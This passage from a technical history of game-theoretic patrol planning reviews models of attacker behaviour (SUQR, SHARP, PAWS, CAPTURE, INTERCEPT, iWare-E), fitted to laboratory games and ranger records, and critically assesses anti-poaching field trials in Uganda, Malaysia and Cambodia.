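Instead of adding these things up, a rational player would multiply each payoff by its probability, so coverage would matter more at a gate where more is at stake. Quantal response and SUQR can therefore give very different predictions. Take an unguarded gate with a reward of 1, and a gate guarded half the time with a reward of 9, each with a penalty of −5. Their expected utilities are 1 and 2, so an attacker following quantal response with λ = 0.76 is about twice as likely to choose the richer gate, whereas one following SUQR is about seven times as likely to choose the unguarded gate. SUQR thus accounts for attackers' preference for thinly guarded gates without the special term that Yang and colleagues had to add to quantal response.

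SUQR's predictions passed the goodness-of-fit test in 51% of Pita's 100 games, compared with 8% for quantal response at λ = 0.76. Pita and colleagues had found that quantal response passed in 17 games at almost the same λ, so the two tests evidently differed in some detail, but both counts are far below 51. Players could also see the defender's payoffs, but adding these to SUQR's score lowered its pass rate to 44%.

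Laboratory experiments may make this model look more accurate than it would be for real attackers. Players see coverage, reward and penalty on a screen as three separate numbers, which makes it natural to weigh them separately, but real attackers may not think in those categories.

### SUQR against MATCH

Nguyen and colleagues then used the model to plan patrols and compared the plans with MATCH's. They chose 22 new sets of payoffs for which the competing programs gave clearly different plans. Across all their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows the number of payoff sets in which each program did significantly better at the 5% level.

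| Game and players | SUQR plan better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 gates, web players | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 gates, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| 24 gates, web players, weights from 8-gate games | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 24 gates, web players, weights fitted to 24-gate games | 11 | 10 | 1 |

MATCH had used a β of 1 and no data, so the researchers also tested versions that drew on their data. One version measured the attacker's loss by his SUQR score instead of his expected utility. Another kept expected utility but chose β by trying 100 values between 0 and 5 against simulated SUQR attackers. SUQR beat each of these by 8 games to 2. Against a version with both changes, it led by only 5 games to 3, with no significant difference in the other 14.

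That last result shows that most of SUQR's advantage over MATCH came from information about how people choose, which MATCH could use too. Once both had it, it made little difference in these games whether the defender exploited the attacker's mistakes or only limited the losses they caused. Nguyen and colleagues still preferred SUQR, partly because tuning MATCH's β means solving a large game many times.

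The experts were current or former members of an elite unit of Israel's Intelligence Corps. They chose better than the web players, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 when estimated under plain quantal response. They also had the higher expected payoff in 34 of 44 games, though only 9 of those differences were significant. They were still far from perfectly rational. SUQR's plans did better than DOBSS's against them in all 22 games, significantly so in 19. This is the best evidence from these years that errors seen in web players also occur in people with security training. But only 27 experts took part, they played the same quick game as the web players, and SUQR's average was higher than MATCH's in only 11 of the 22 games.

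In the larger game, nine guards protected 24 gates. SUQR with its old weights beat MATCH by 8 games to 3, a smaller margin than with eight gates. After the researchers refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger game, the margin widened to 11 to 1. The new weights were larger in magnitude, with coverage at −15.29, but their order of importance stayed the same. The refitted version seems to have been tested on the same 22 sets of payoffs that supplied the data, so the gain would probably be smaller in an unfamiliar game.

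### Poachers who learn from success and failure

In all these experiments each player faced a given plan only once, but poachers set snares repeatedly and learn each time whether they got away with it. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) extended the security game to five rounds. Players acted as poachers placing a snare in one of 25 squares of a park, where nine rangers protected nine squares at a time. A map showed the coverage of each square. A successful snare earned points for the density of animals in its square, minus a deduction for distance, while the defender lost the full value of the animals.

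For each model of the attacker, the researchers recruited a new group of players. Everyone faced the maximin plan in round one, since there were no data yet. After each round, the researchers refitted the model to all the choices so far and drew up the next plan. Getting players to return was hard, so the researchers paid them 50 cents a round and a $2.50 bonus for finishing, and sent repeated reminders. On average, 38 players per group completed all five rounds, which took a little over two weeks.

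SUQR failed at once because the fitted weight on coverage was positive, at 2.9 in one park and 1.4 in another, which implied that poachers preferred squares with more rangers. Kar and colleagues prove that when the weight is positive, the best plan under the model is always a fixed posting, so some squares would never have a ranger.

The players did not in fact like rangers. They avoided the most heavily guarded squares and went for those with moderate or low coverage. Kar and colleagues blame the way SUQR treats probability, in which each extra point of coverage deters equally. They replaced x_i in the score with

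f(x_i) = δ × x_i^γ / (δ × x_i^γ + (1 − x_i)^γ)

and fitted δ and γ along with the weights. The weight on coverage then turned negative. In one example, with δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, coverage of 10% counts as about 1%, 25% as 14% and 50% as 69%. Players behaved as if a thin guard were almost no guard and a heavy one almost certain capture. Prospect theory's curve has the opposite shape.

The maximin plan probably contributed to the wrong sign too. It equalises the defender's loss across squares, so it puts more rangers where there are more animals. When every player sees only that plan, a fitted model cannot easily separate the effect of animals on a poacher's choice of square from the effect of rangers.

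The same problem also hurt the results in round two. Kar and colleagues added the new treatment of probability and separate weights for animals and distance to SUQR, which roughly halved its prediction error. They made the same changes to two variants, one with a separate set of weights for each attack and one that plans for the worst of the observed sets. All three did significantly worse in round two than the maximin plan, which uses no data. In the park where animals were densest near the edges, the defender got −5.26 with the improved SUQR and −0.18 with maximin.

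More players in round one would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same plan. Each square had one level of coverage, so the data covered only a few combinations of animals, distance and rangers. The fitted model's predictions for other combinations were guesses, and the new plan moved rangers in ways that produced those untested combinations. By rounds four and five the players had seen many more levels of coverage, and the improved SUQR overtook maximin. Its total over the five rounds passed maximin's in only one park, and only in the last round. The two variants never made up their early losses. In a real park a round might last months, and a ranger force that lost many animals in the second round might give up on the method before the fifth.

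The players also reacted to the result of their previous attack. They chose a similar square in the next round 75% of the time after a success, compared with 52% after a failure. Some of that gap may arise because cautious players who favour thinly guarded squares succeed more often and may choose similar squares regardless of the result.

Kar and colleagues built both findings into a model called SHARP (Stochastic Human behavior model with AttRactiveness and Probability weighting). For each combination of coverage, animals, penalty and distance, it records

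V = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

in each round, and averages V over the rounds to get an attractiveness, A, between −1 and 1. It then adjusts the fitted score. Where A is positive, it gives more weight to the animals and less to rangers and distance, by a fraction d × A. For combinations that nobody has tried, it borrows a value from the five most similar ones. The factor d is a measure of trust in the data, which the researchers set by rule instead of fitting. After round one it is 1/4, and it rises to 1 after round four. In one of their examples, a square where every attack succeeded in round one becomes about three times as likely a target, relative to the others, as the unadjusted score implies.

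SHARP did significantly better than the other models in every round after the first, in four parks with different animal layouts. Its margin over maximin could be small. In the park where SUQR did so badly, the defender got −0.10 in round two with SHARP and −0.18 with maximin, so most of SHARP's early advantage over SUQR came from avoiding a very bad result. Caution about the data helped, since with d fixed at 1 from the start, SHARP still beat SUQR but did significantly worse than the normal version.

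*Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, a workshop paper (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015), adds that results may depend on how the planner fits the weights, and compares maximum likelihood with Bayesian updating. A longer study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), tried other formulas for how people treat probability and found the same S-shaped curve. It also tested SHARP against wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia and reports that SHARP again did better. These experts know the setting better than web players do, but they have no more reason to choose as a poacher would.

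### Thieves on the metro

Unlike a poacher, who decides where to set his snare before he leaves home, a phone thief may go wherever an opportunity turns up and leave when he sees an officer. Abbasi, Short and colleagues built a game around this kind of offender in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015). Players travelled between six metro stations collecting stars, while two officers each patrolled three of the stations. A player who arrived to find an officer got nothing but was not penalised. Players could see how much of their time the officers spent at each station, but not how they moved between stations. After each visit, the game had a 10% chance of ending.

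The researchers fitted ten models to 70% of the choices made by 167 players and kept the rest for testing. Two of the models were identical once fitted, so the researchers scored nine, along with a perfectly rational player. The table shows total prediction error as a share of the total observed, where lower is better.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 86% |
| Quantal response | 79% |
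| Quantal response with a power formula, from earlier work on metro crime | 75% |
| SUQR | 72% |
| SUQR, with different weights when an officer is in sight | 71% |
| The same, with S-shaped treatment of probability | 68% |
| The same, with stars judged against those at the current station | 68% |

SUQR's score here combined the stars, the coverage, the distance to the station and the number of its connections. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that SUQR predicts better than quantal response, and that adding ideas from prospect theory improves it further. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. The most elaborate model clearly beat plain quantal response (p = 0.005), but its advantage over the simplest SUQR could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

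As in the poaching game, the fitted probability curve had the opposite shape to prospect theory's. Players treated coverage below about 13% as lower than it was and coverage above that as higher. They also seemed to care more about gaining stars than about losing them, which reverses the usual finding. This may be partly because there was no penalty for meeting an officer, so the only possible loss was a wasted trip.

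Even the best of these models had about four-fifths as much error as the model that assumed a perfectly rational player. The researchers compared only predictions and did not design patrols from the fitted models, so the experiment cannot show how many more thefts a planner would prevent by using the best one.

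## 2013–2018: Models of poachers learned from ranger records

In the laboratory games, researchers knew which target every player had attacked. To fit the same models to real attackers, they needed records of real attacks, which wildlife parks kept. Rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda note where and when they find snares, carcasses and other signs of illegal activity, and by 2016 researchers had twelve years of these notes. Rangers can record only what they find, so a square kilometre with no recorded snares may be safe or may not have been searched properly. Much of the modelling work in this period went into distinguishing these two cases.

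### Many poachers over many rounds

In *When Security Games Go Green*, Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015) adapted security games to poaching and illegal fishing, where many attackers strike repeatedly and seldom study the patrols for long. They called these green security games.

The game runs for a fixed number of rounds, each perhaps a month long. At the start of a round the defender chooses her coverage probabilities, and each day she draws the guards' postings from them. Each attacker also picks one target a day. He may not know that the plan has changed, so his belief about coverage blends the current plan with those of recent rounds:

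believed coverage in round t = m_0 × (plan in round t) + m_1 × (plan in round t − 1) + …

The weights add up to 1 and cover only the rounds the poacher can remember. He then chooses a target according to SUQR, the laboratory model that weighs coverage, reward and penalty separately. If m_0, the weight on the current plan, is 1, he always knows that plan, and each round is an ordinary Stackelberg security game.

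A defender can exploit attackers who are slow to notice changes in her patrols. Suppose a ranger has guarded two equally valuable areas at random for a year, and the poachers update their beliefs about the patrols every two weeks. If she continues, she catches half the snares. If she instead spends the first half of January entirely in area 1, she still catches half, because the poachers are still splitting their snares evenly. They then learn that area 2 was unguarded and put all their snares there. She moves to area 2 for the second half of the month and catches all of them, for a total of 75% over the month.

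A defender who plans only a few rounds ahead can do badly. In another example from Fang and colleagues, the defender gets a large payoff, taken here as 100, for meeting the poacher in area 2, 3 for missing him there and 2 for meeting him in area 1. He always goes to the area she left unguarded in the previous round. She was last in area 1, so he is now in area 2. If she plans two rounds ahead, she can meet him now for 100 and again next round for 2, or wait now for 3 and meet him next round for 100. Waiting gives the higher total, but she faces the same choice next round and waits again. She averages about 3 a round, while a defender who alternates between the areas averages 51. Fang and colleagues suggest giving future rounds less weight, and in this example a discount of more than about 1% per round is enough to stop her waiting.

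They tested these methods in simulated games with 100 attackers, ten targets and four guards. Planning two rounds ahead helped most when the current plan made up less than half of the attackers' belief, and made little difference when attackers knew the current plan exactly. The defender also has to judge the attackers' memory correctly. For example, alternating between two plans gains almost nothing against attackers who average the last two rounds, because that average never changes. In most of the tests, the defender knew how long attackers remembered and how they weighted each round, which a park warden would have to guess.

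### The first version of PAWS

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) had already applied a simpler repeated game to poaching, with attackers who always know the current plan. Yang, Ford and colleagues designed it for Queen Elizabeth National Park and described it in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (2014). PAWS divides the park into cells of one square kilometre, and an attack is a snare set in one of them. Cells with many animals attract the poacher, but distance deters him because he has to carry the meat out. If rangers catch him, he pays a fine on top of the cost of the trip.

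In the laboratory, researchers had fitted one set of SUQR weights to everybody. Yang and colleagues fitted separate weights to each of about 760 people who had played 25 to 30 of the earlier web games. In cross-validation, the individual weights made each choice about 1.7 times as probable as the shared weights did. Each weight was roughly normally distributed across people, so PAWS assumes that poachers' weights also follow a normal distribution and has to estimate its mean and spread.

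The rangers' records contain two kinds of evidence about those weights. Rangers usually find a wire snare without finding the poacher, because he can leave it unattended and come back later. Yang and colleagues call these snares anonymous. Occasionally rangers catch a poacher who tells them where he set his snares, and a series of these identified snares is enough to estimate his weights.

PAWS combines data from captured poachers and anonymous snares. It fits weights to each captured poacher and calculates the mean and spread of those weights. It then draws a sample of simulated poachers from that distribution and predicts where in the park their snares would be. It adjusts how much each simulated poacher counts, within set limits, until the predicted pattern matches that of the anonymous snares as closely as possible.

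The planner then searches for the coverage probabilities that give the defender the best average result against this population, starting from many random points as BRQR does. The rangers follow the maximin plan in the first round because there is no data yet. After each round, the program refits the distribution and computes a new plan.

In simulations with 20 targets and five guards, rangers found 50 anonymous snares and caught three poachers in each round. Using both kinds of record worked better than using either alone, and all three methods did far better than keeping the maximin plan. But the simulated poachers came from the same kind of distribution that PAWS assumes, so the tests show that the program can recover the weights of SUQR poachers, but not whether real poachers choose that way.

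Yang and colleagues also tried treating each anonymous snare as the work of a separate poacher, but Fang and colleagues show that this can badly misestimate a poacher's preferences. Suppose two cells are equally attractive except that one has slightly more rangers, and the poacher hardly cares about rangers. He is about equally likely to choose either. If his single snare turns up in the better-guarded cell, maximum likelihood estimates that he is infinitely attracted to rangers, because that makes his choice certain. If it turns up in the other cell, the estimate is that he is infinitely averse to them. Fang and colleagues instead start with a range of plausible weights and use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities with each snare. In their simulations, this did almost as well as knowing the true weights.

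PAWS also assumes that the snares rangers find are spread over the park in about the same way as the snares poachers set. Yang and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, and better fitting does not remove it.

### What an empty record means

Rangers find more snares where they walk more. A simple formula for this, which Kar, Ford and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, adapted from conservation research, puts the chance of finding signs of poaching in a cell, if there are any, at

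1 − exp(−β × c)

where c is the patrol effort in the cell and β measures how good the rangers are at searching. Suppose β is 0.2 for each kilometre walked, and compare two imaginary cells over a season:

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance patrolled | 10 km | 1 km |
| Chance that poachers set snares | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that rangers find them, if there | 86% | 18% |
| Chance of a snare on record | 26% | 11% |
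| Chance of snares after a season with none on record | 5% | 55% |

Poachers use cell B twice as often as cell A, but the records make A look more than twice as dangerous. A planner who trusts the records will move rangers from B to A. If she moves half of B's patrols and the poachers carry on as before, the chance of a record in B falls to about 6%, so B looks even safer. The last row shows that an empty record in A is good evidence that no poachers came, whereas poachers probably came to B even if its record is empty.

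If the planner knew β, she could correct the records by dividing the 11% by the 18%, which gives the true 60%. But she has to estimate β from the same records, and the figures for cell B fit equally well whether poachers come 60% of the time and rangers miss most of their snares, or poachers come about 11% of the time and rangers miss almost nothing.

The planner could try to tell these explanations apart by sending more patrols. At 10 km a season, rangers in B would find snares in 52% of seasons if the first is right, and still in about 11% if the second is. But poachers may notice the extra patrols. If they then cut their visits from 60% of seasons to 13%, the rangers will keep finding snares in 11% of seasons, and the planner will wrongly conclude that B was never dangerous. Patrols affect both where poachers go and what rangers see, and the records show only the combined effect.

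*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes a method that can, in theory, recover an attacker's preferences from his responses to only three patrol plans. The method needs many attacks under each plan and an attacker who doesn't adapt, and it assumes that the attacks the defender observes are a fair sample of all attacks.

Recorded attacks are also rare. In the data that Kar and colleagues used to test their models, about 3% of the Ugandan cells had a recorded attack in 2014. A model that predicted no attacks anywhere would have been right for about 97% of the cells but would have identified none of the attacks. Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues (2018), who worked with conservationists and a forest bureau in China, also describe a few positive records among a great many negative ones.

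### CAPTURE separates poaching from detection

Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, built a model with one layer for what poachers do and another for what rangers see. CAPTURE stands for Comprehensive Anti-Poaching tool with Temporal and observation Uncertainty REasoning. Its attack layer gives the probability that poachers use a cell in a given period as

1 / (1 + exp(−s))

where s is a weighted sum of the cell's features, the current coverage, and whether poachers used the cell in the previous period. The features are animal density, slope, habitat, plant growth, and the distances to roads, rivers and villages. The detection layer multiplies the chance that rangers visit the cell by the chance that they notice signs of poaching there, which also depends on the features. CAPTURE treats a cell that nobody patrolled as missing data instead of as a cell without poaching.

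Nobody knows where the poachers went, so the program has to estimate that along with the weights. It starts with a guess at the weights and uses it to calculate the probability that poachers were in each cell in each period, given the records. This is the calculation behind the bottom row of the table above, except that it also links each period to the one before. The program then refits the weights as if those probabilities were observations, and repeats both steps until the weights barely change. The resulting weights can be poor, so the program runs the procedure from 20 different starting guesses.

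Learning the model's weights took nearly 24 hours on average. Nguyen and colleagues cut the time to about five and a half hours by updating the weights for attack and detection in turn. They cut it to under four hours by first running the program on cells of 16 square kilometres and then continuing from the five best answers.

They fitted the model to records from 2003 to 2014. Each test used four years of data to predict the next year's, with separate models for each of four seasons and two kinds of poaching. They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell with a recorded sign of poaching above a randomly chosen cell without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

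| Model | Commercial animals | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| CAPTURE without past poaching | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SUQR | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.56 |

SUQR, which best predicted players in the laboratory, did little better than guessing in the park. CAPTURE's advantage seems to come mostly from its detection layer. Even without past poaching as an input, CAPTURE scored about 0.14 more than logistic regression, which has the same form as its attack layer. Adding that input raised the score by only another 0.03 or 0.04.

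These scores measure how well CAPTURE predicts what rangers will record, given where they patrol, but don't directly measure how well it predicts what poachers will do. A model given patrol locations can score well partly because rangers record nothing in places they don't visit.

Nguyen and colleagues also read the fitted weights as evidence about poachers. In one model, poaching in the previous period multiplied the odds of poaching in the current one by about 70. The weights on patrol coverage were negative, so poachers seemed to avoid rangers, and the researchers call this the first real-world evidence that patrols affect poachers' behaviour. The size of the effect is much less certain. For one season and type of poaching, the weight was −0.7 in 2011, −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Ten more percentage points of coverage would cut the odds of poaching by 7% under the 2011 weight and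 by 82% under the 2014 weight. The four-year training periods overlap, so if these weights come from those periods, the 2013 and 2014 models share three-quarters of their data. Poachers are unlikely to have changed that much. More plausibly, the model cannot reliably estimate from these records how much patrols deter them.

CAPTURE's planner chooses the coverage probabilities that minimise the expected loss of animals, using the weight on coverage to predict how poachers will respond. In simulations, its plans beat SUQR's plans, the maximin plan and the rangers' real patrols. But the simulated poachers behaved as CAPTURE predicts, so the comparison favoured CAPTURE.

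### INTERCEPT replaces the choice model with decision trees

Kar and colleagues wanted to know where poachers would strike next, so they looked at CAPTURE's attack layer on its own. It sometimes predicted near-certain attacks in 80% of the cells. They attributed this to the fitting procedure, which scores the model only on how well it matches the rangers' records, and those records depend on both layers. In the imaginary cell B, for example, a model in which poachers come every season and rangers find 11% of their snares matches the records as well as the true rates do.

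Researchers tried to repair the attack layer by simplifying the detection formula, using the previous period's patrols in place of the current ones, and making remote areas less attractive to poachers. None of these changes solved the problem. They also objected that the whole family of models was impractical. Fitting one took about six hours, too slow for park staff with limited computing power, and a wildlife expert could not easily judge whether a sum of ten weighted features made sense.

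Their replacement, INTERCEPT (INTERpretable Classification Ensemble to Protect Threatened species), is a set of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cells through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell is near a road, to predict whether each will be attacked. For training, Kar and colleagues labelled a cell as open to attack if rangers had recorded any attack there since 2003. Pooling the years makes an empty record more informative. In the imaginary cell B, the chance of at least one record rises from 11% in one season to 68% over ten. But the pooled label does not distinguish recent poaching from poaching that ended years ago.

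A plain decision tree treats each cell separately, although poaching tends to cluster. To account for this, INTERCEPT trains one tree, marks the cells that border several predicted attacks, and trains a second tree that can use this mark as a feature. It combines two trees of this kind with a plain one and two more whose training penalised false alarms less heavily, since an apparent false alarm may be a snare that nobody found. INTERCEPT predicts an attack in a cell if at least three of the five trees do.

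The researchers trained the models on all records up to 2013 to predict attacks in 2014, and on all records up to 2014 to predict attacks in 2015. Precision is the share of predicted cells that had a recorded attack, and recall is the share of cells with recorded attacks that the model predicted. Measured precision falls when rangers miss snares, so the researchers also used a score called L&L, which is recall squared divided by the share of all cells that the model predicts. A model that predicts attacks everywhere scores 1.

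| Model | 2014 precision | 2014 recall | 2014 L&L | 2015 precision | 2015 recall | 2015 L&L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 3.52 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE, previous period's patrols | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| One decision tree | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 2.01 |
| INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 3.46 |

In 2015 INTERCEPT predicted attacks in about 5% of the cells, and these included 41% of the cells where rangers recorded an attack. CAPTURE predicted attacks in about 37% of the cells, which included 63% of those with recorded attacks. INTERCEPT is much more useful to a park that can patrol only a few places well. Its recall and precision also depend on how many of its five trees must vote for an attack. If one vote is enough, recall rises to 0.68 and precision falls to 0.23, and if all five must agree, recall is 0.16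 and precision is 0.89.

In 2014 a single tree did worse than CAPTURE, so that year's gain came from combining trees, although Kar and colleagues present the result as a win for simple models over complex ones. CAPTURE used the current patrols, which a forecaster would not know, and the single tree did better than the version of CAPTURE that used only past patrols.

Some choices in the test probably helped INTERCEPT. The researchers counted CAPTURE as predicting an attack in any cell whose probability was at least the average, and a stricter cut-off would have raised its precision. They also compared 193 versions of 41 models on the same two years, and the best of them would probably do somewhat worse in a new year. They removed cells whose records contradicted those of similar cells in the training data, about 10% of the test data, which made the test easier for every model. But 2015 was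 a hard year to predict because the method of collecting data had changed, and INTERCEPT held up much better than CAPTURE.

INTERCEPT's rules were also easy to explain. Kar and colleagues could explain any prediction with at most five rules, which an expert from the Wildlife Conservation Society helped to check and improve. They believe the authorities would not have agreed to a field trial without this. The trial was useful because scores on historical data cannot show what happens in places that rangers seldom visit.

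### iWare-E and the reliability of empty records

INTERCEPT reduces the penalty for false alarms in two of its trees, but by the same amount in every cell, regardless of how often rangers have searched it. In 2018, *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, by Gholami, McCarthy and colleagues, returned to the problem that rangers may have missed poaching in some cells recorded as free of it. Its method, iWare-E (imperfect-observation aWare Ensemble), uses patrol effort to decide how far to trust a record of no poaching.

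The program trains several learners on different selections of the data. Every selection includes all the recorded attacks, because a snare that rangers found was certainly there, but leaves out empty records whose patrol effort is below that selection's minimum. A minimum of 5 km a season, for example, removes the empty records for the imaginary cell B but not those for cell A. The program then combines the learners' predictions, with weights that depend on the patrol effort in the cell.

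Using only the strictest selection would replace one bias with another. Rangers record snares in cell B in about one season out of ten. If the program drops the records from the other nine, only records of poaching remain, and B looks as if poachers use it every season. Learners with a lower minimum keep some of the doubtful empty records, which lowers the estimate. This is a practical compromise. Unlike CAPTURE's detection layer, it does not try to estimate how many snares the rangers missed.

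The method works with many learning algorithms, including decision trees. Researchers on the same project later reported that it raised AUC by 0.1 on average across the algorithms they tried. As with CAPTURE, AUC here measures how well the model predicts what rangers record.

### How poachers would respond to new patrols

Replacing choice models with predictors made forecasts more accurate and, with INTERCEPT, easier to run and explain. But planners also need to know how poachers will respond when patrols change, and each new model was less useful for predicting that.

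Suppose two identical cells have the same coverage, and the defender adds 20 percentage points to the first. In SUQR, a poacher always attacks somewhere, so guarding one cell more heavily sends him to another. With the weight on coverage from the laboratory games, a poacher who was equally likely to choose either cell now chooses the first 12% of the time and the second 88% of the time. CAPTURE treats each cell separately, so a poacher deterred from one cell does not move to another. With the same weight and the same starting chance of attack, poaching in the first cell also falls from 50% to 12%, but in the second it stays at 50%.

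The best patrol strategy depends on whether poachers respond to patrols by moving elsewhere or giving up. Heavy patrols in one part of the park may achieve little if poachers only move, but they save animals if poachers give up. Ranger records can't easily show which happens, because rangers don't choose their routes at random and they see more signs of poaching where they go more often.

INTERCEPT's trees use each cell's average patrol effort, but their training doesn't separate its effect on poachers from its effect on what rangers find. In cell B, if poachers don't react, raising patrols from 1 km to 10 km lifts the chance of a record from 11% to 52%. A predictor trained on such data may associate patrols with more poaching, and a planner who took that as a description of poachers' behavior would conclude that rangers attract them. iWare-E has a similar limit: it can help estimate how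 likely rangers are to find snares at a given level of effort, which helps a planner choose where to search but doesn't predict how poachers will react to the search.

A planner who gave up SUQR or CAPTURE for INTERCEPT lost an explicit forecast of how poachers would respond to patrols, but she had little reason to trust that forecast. SUQR makes a definite prediction of the response, but the evidence for it came from people playing games on a screen, and in the Ugandan park it was barely better than guessing at where rangers would find signs of poaching. CAPTURE was fitted to ranger records, but its estimate of the strength of the response changed enormously from one year to the next.

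Poachers may respond by moving elsewhere once rangers start to follow a map of predicted poaching. The designers of the air marshals' system had warned of the same problem with patrols based on past incidents.

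## 2014 onwards: Field tests of patrols and predictions

Old records could show only whether a model fitted the past, so researchers needed new patrols to find out whether it was useful to rangers. They began field trials in Uganda in 2014 and later ran others in Malaysia and Cambodia. In Los Angeles, police tried computer-generated schedules against fare evasion on the metro.

A field trial can test a prediction of where attacks occur, a claim that one patrol plan will stop more attacks than another, or a model of how attackers respond when patrols change, including how often they choose badly. A plan based on a correct prediction can still fail, for instance because poachers leave as soon as rangers arrive.

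### Routes that patrols could follow

In spring 2014, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park tested the patrol-planning program PAWS for three days. One of its routes crossed a body of water, so they walked around it. That November, a team in a Malaysian forest used the program for four days, and it sent them up a slope they could hardly climb. In *PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) attribute these problems to a planner that ignored the terrain. The planner also set the coverage of each square without checking whether any set of patrol routes could provide it. For example, if every patrol starts at the base camp and has time for only one other square, the camp's square must get at least as much coverage as all the others combined.

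Some of the researchers went on patrol, and the group then rebuilt the planner around ridgelines, streams and river banks, which animals, poachers and patrols all use. The new planner divided the ground into pieces 50 metres across, worked out the easiest paths between them, and counted each kilometre of height gained on gentle slopes as 8 extra kilometres on the flat. A day's patrol could cover the equivalent of 10 flat kilometres. From a typical camp, the planner chose at random among about 12 routes, with a set probability for each.

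In Malaysia, PAWS patrols found 0.86 signs of people and 0.41 signs of animals per kilometre. Earlier tiger survey patrols in the same area had found 0.57 and 0.18 over 625 km. Fang and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fair because the patrols had different aims. The PAWS patrols also covered only 130 km, or about three trips of average length. The signs of people included a lighter, marks on trees and an old camp, so they do not measure current poaching. Sending teams along the ridges without using game theory might also have worked as well.

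The Malaysian trial tested whether people could carry out the plan, and by August 2015 they mostly could. The human planners said that the program's most probable routes were close to the ones they would have chosen. This suggests that the routes were sensible, but also that the program mainly saved effort and randomised the patrols, and Fang and colleagues expected randomisation to help only in the long run. The program assumed that poachers follow SUQR. No team walked routes designed for a perfectly rational poacher, so the trial could not show whether that assumption helped.

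### A month in two neglected areas

The first field test of a learned prediction used INTERCEPT, the set of decision trees. Kar and colleagues picked two areas of Queen Elizabeth park, each about 9 square kilometres, where INTERCEPT predicted several attacks and rangers had seldom gone. Rangers patrolled the areas on foot for a month. The researchers gave the rangers GPS points to aim for, and the rangers decided for themselves where to search nearby. They found an elephant that poachers had killed for its tusks, an active wire snare, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten unset antelope snares.

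Counting each cache as one, the rangers made 25 finds. The monthly average in and around those areas from 2003 to 2015 was 2.28, so Kar and colleagues report a tenfold increase. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes, all from the same week. Excluding trespassing, the rangers made 6 finds, compared with an average of about 2.

The old average is also a poor baseline. Rangers had rarely searched these places, so a month of patrols would have raised the count even if the poachers did nothing different, and Kar and colleagues compared finds per month, not per kilometre walked. Rangers may also look harder where they know a computer expects poaching. The patrols did show that poachers were using places the rangers had thought less important. But Kar and colleagues had no areas of low predicted risk for comparison, so they could not show that such areas were any safer.

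### Hiding the forecast from the rangers

A larger trial in the same park, reported in *Taking it for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017), compared areas of high and low predicted risk without telling the rangers which were which. It used a newer model based on decision trees, which also takes account of the recent history of neighbouring squares in places with enough data. The trial covered 5 high-risk and 22 low-risk areas, chosen from 544 candidates of 9 square kilometres each. All the candidates were within 5 km of a ranger post, and none had been patrolled unusually often or rarely. An area counted as high-risk if the model predicted attacks in at least five of its nine squares.

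The predictions covered November 2016 to March 2017, when rangers walked 452 km in the 27 areas. They recorded 15 snare sightings over 130 km in the high-risk areas and 4 over 322 km in the low-risk ones, so the rate per kilometre was about nine times as high in the high-risk areas. Gholami and colleagues give the ratio as twelve, apparently because they divided rounded rates. The park's overall rate in the same months a year earlier was between the high-risk and low-risk rates.

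Rangers found snares in only two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk ones. The published average and standard deviation imply that the two high-risk areas had 12 and 3 sightings. One area therefore accounted for 12 of the 19 sightings in the whole experiment, and since a poacher may set many snares in one place, one person or group could be responsible for all 12.

Gholami and colleagues call the difference between the groups significant but give no test. If each area counts once, as either having snares or not, an exact test gives p ≈ 0.22, so a split this uneven would not be unusual even if the forecast were useless. Counting every sighting separately would give a far smaller p-value, but it would treat 12 sightings in one place as 12 independent pieces of evidence. Gholami, Ford and colleagues later reported the same counts and distances in *Evaluation of Predictive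 Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, but said that the trial had lasted eight months, without explaining the discrepancy.

### Three levels of risk in two countries

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reported better evidence from two other parks. The researchers sorted areas into high, medium and low risk and again did not tell the rangers which was which. They chose only areas with little past patrolling, so that the model could not succeed just by identifying known poaching spots.

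The test in Murchison Falls National Park, a Ugandan savanna 500 km from Queen Elizabeth, used blocks of 4 square kilometres and an iWare-E model built from decision trees. The test in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia used five blocks of 9 square kilometres for each level of risk. Its model was trained only on dry-season records, because rivers cut off much of the park in the wet season. Srepok had 72 rangers for about 4,300 square kilometres, and they patrolled by motorbike.

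The table gives the results for the first three of the four trials. A cell is one square kilometre, and a cell with several snares counts once.

| Trial | Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with poaching | Km patrolled per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 (33%) | 4.0 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 (24%) | 1.5 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 (20%) | 1.3 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 (47%) | 5.5 |
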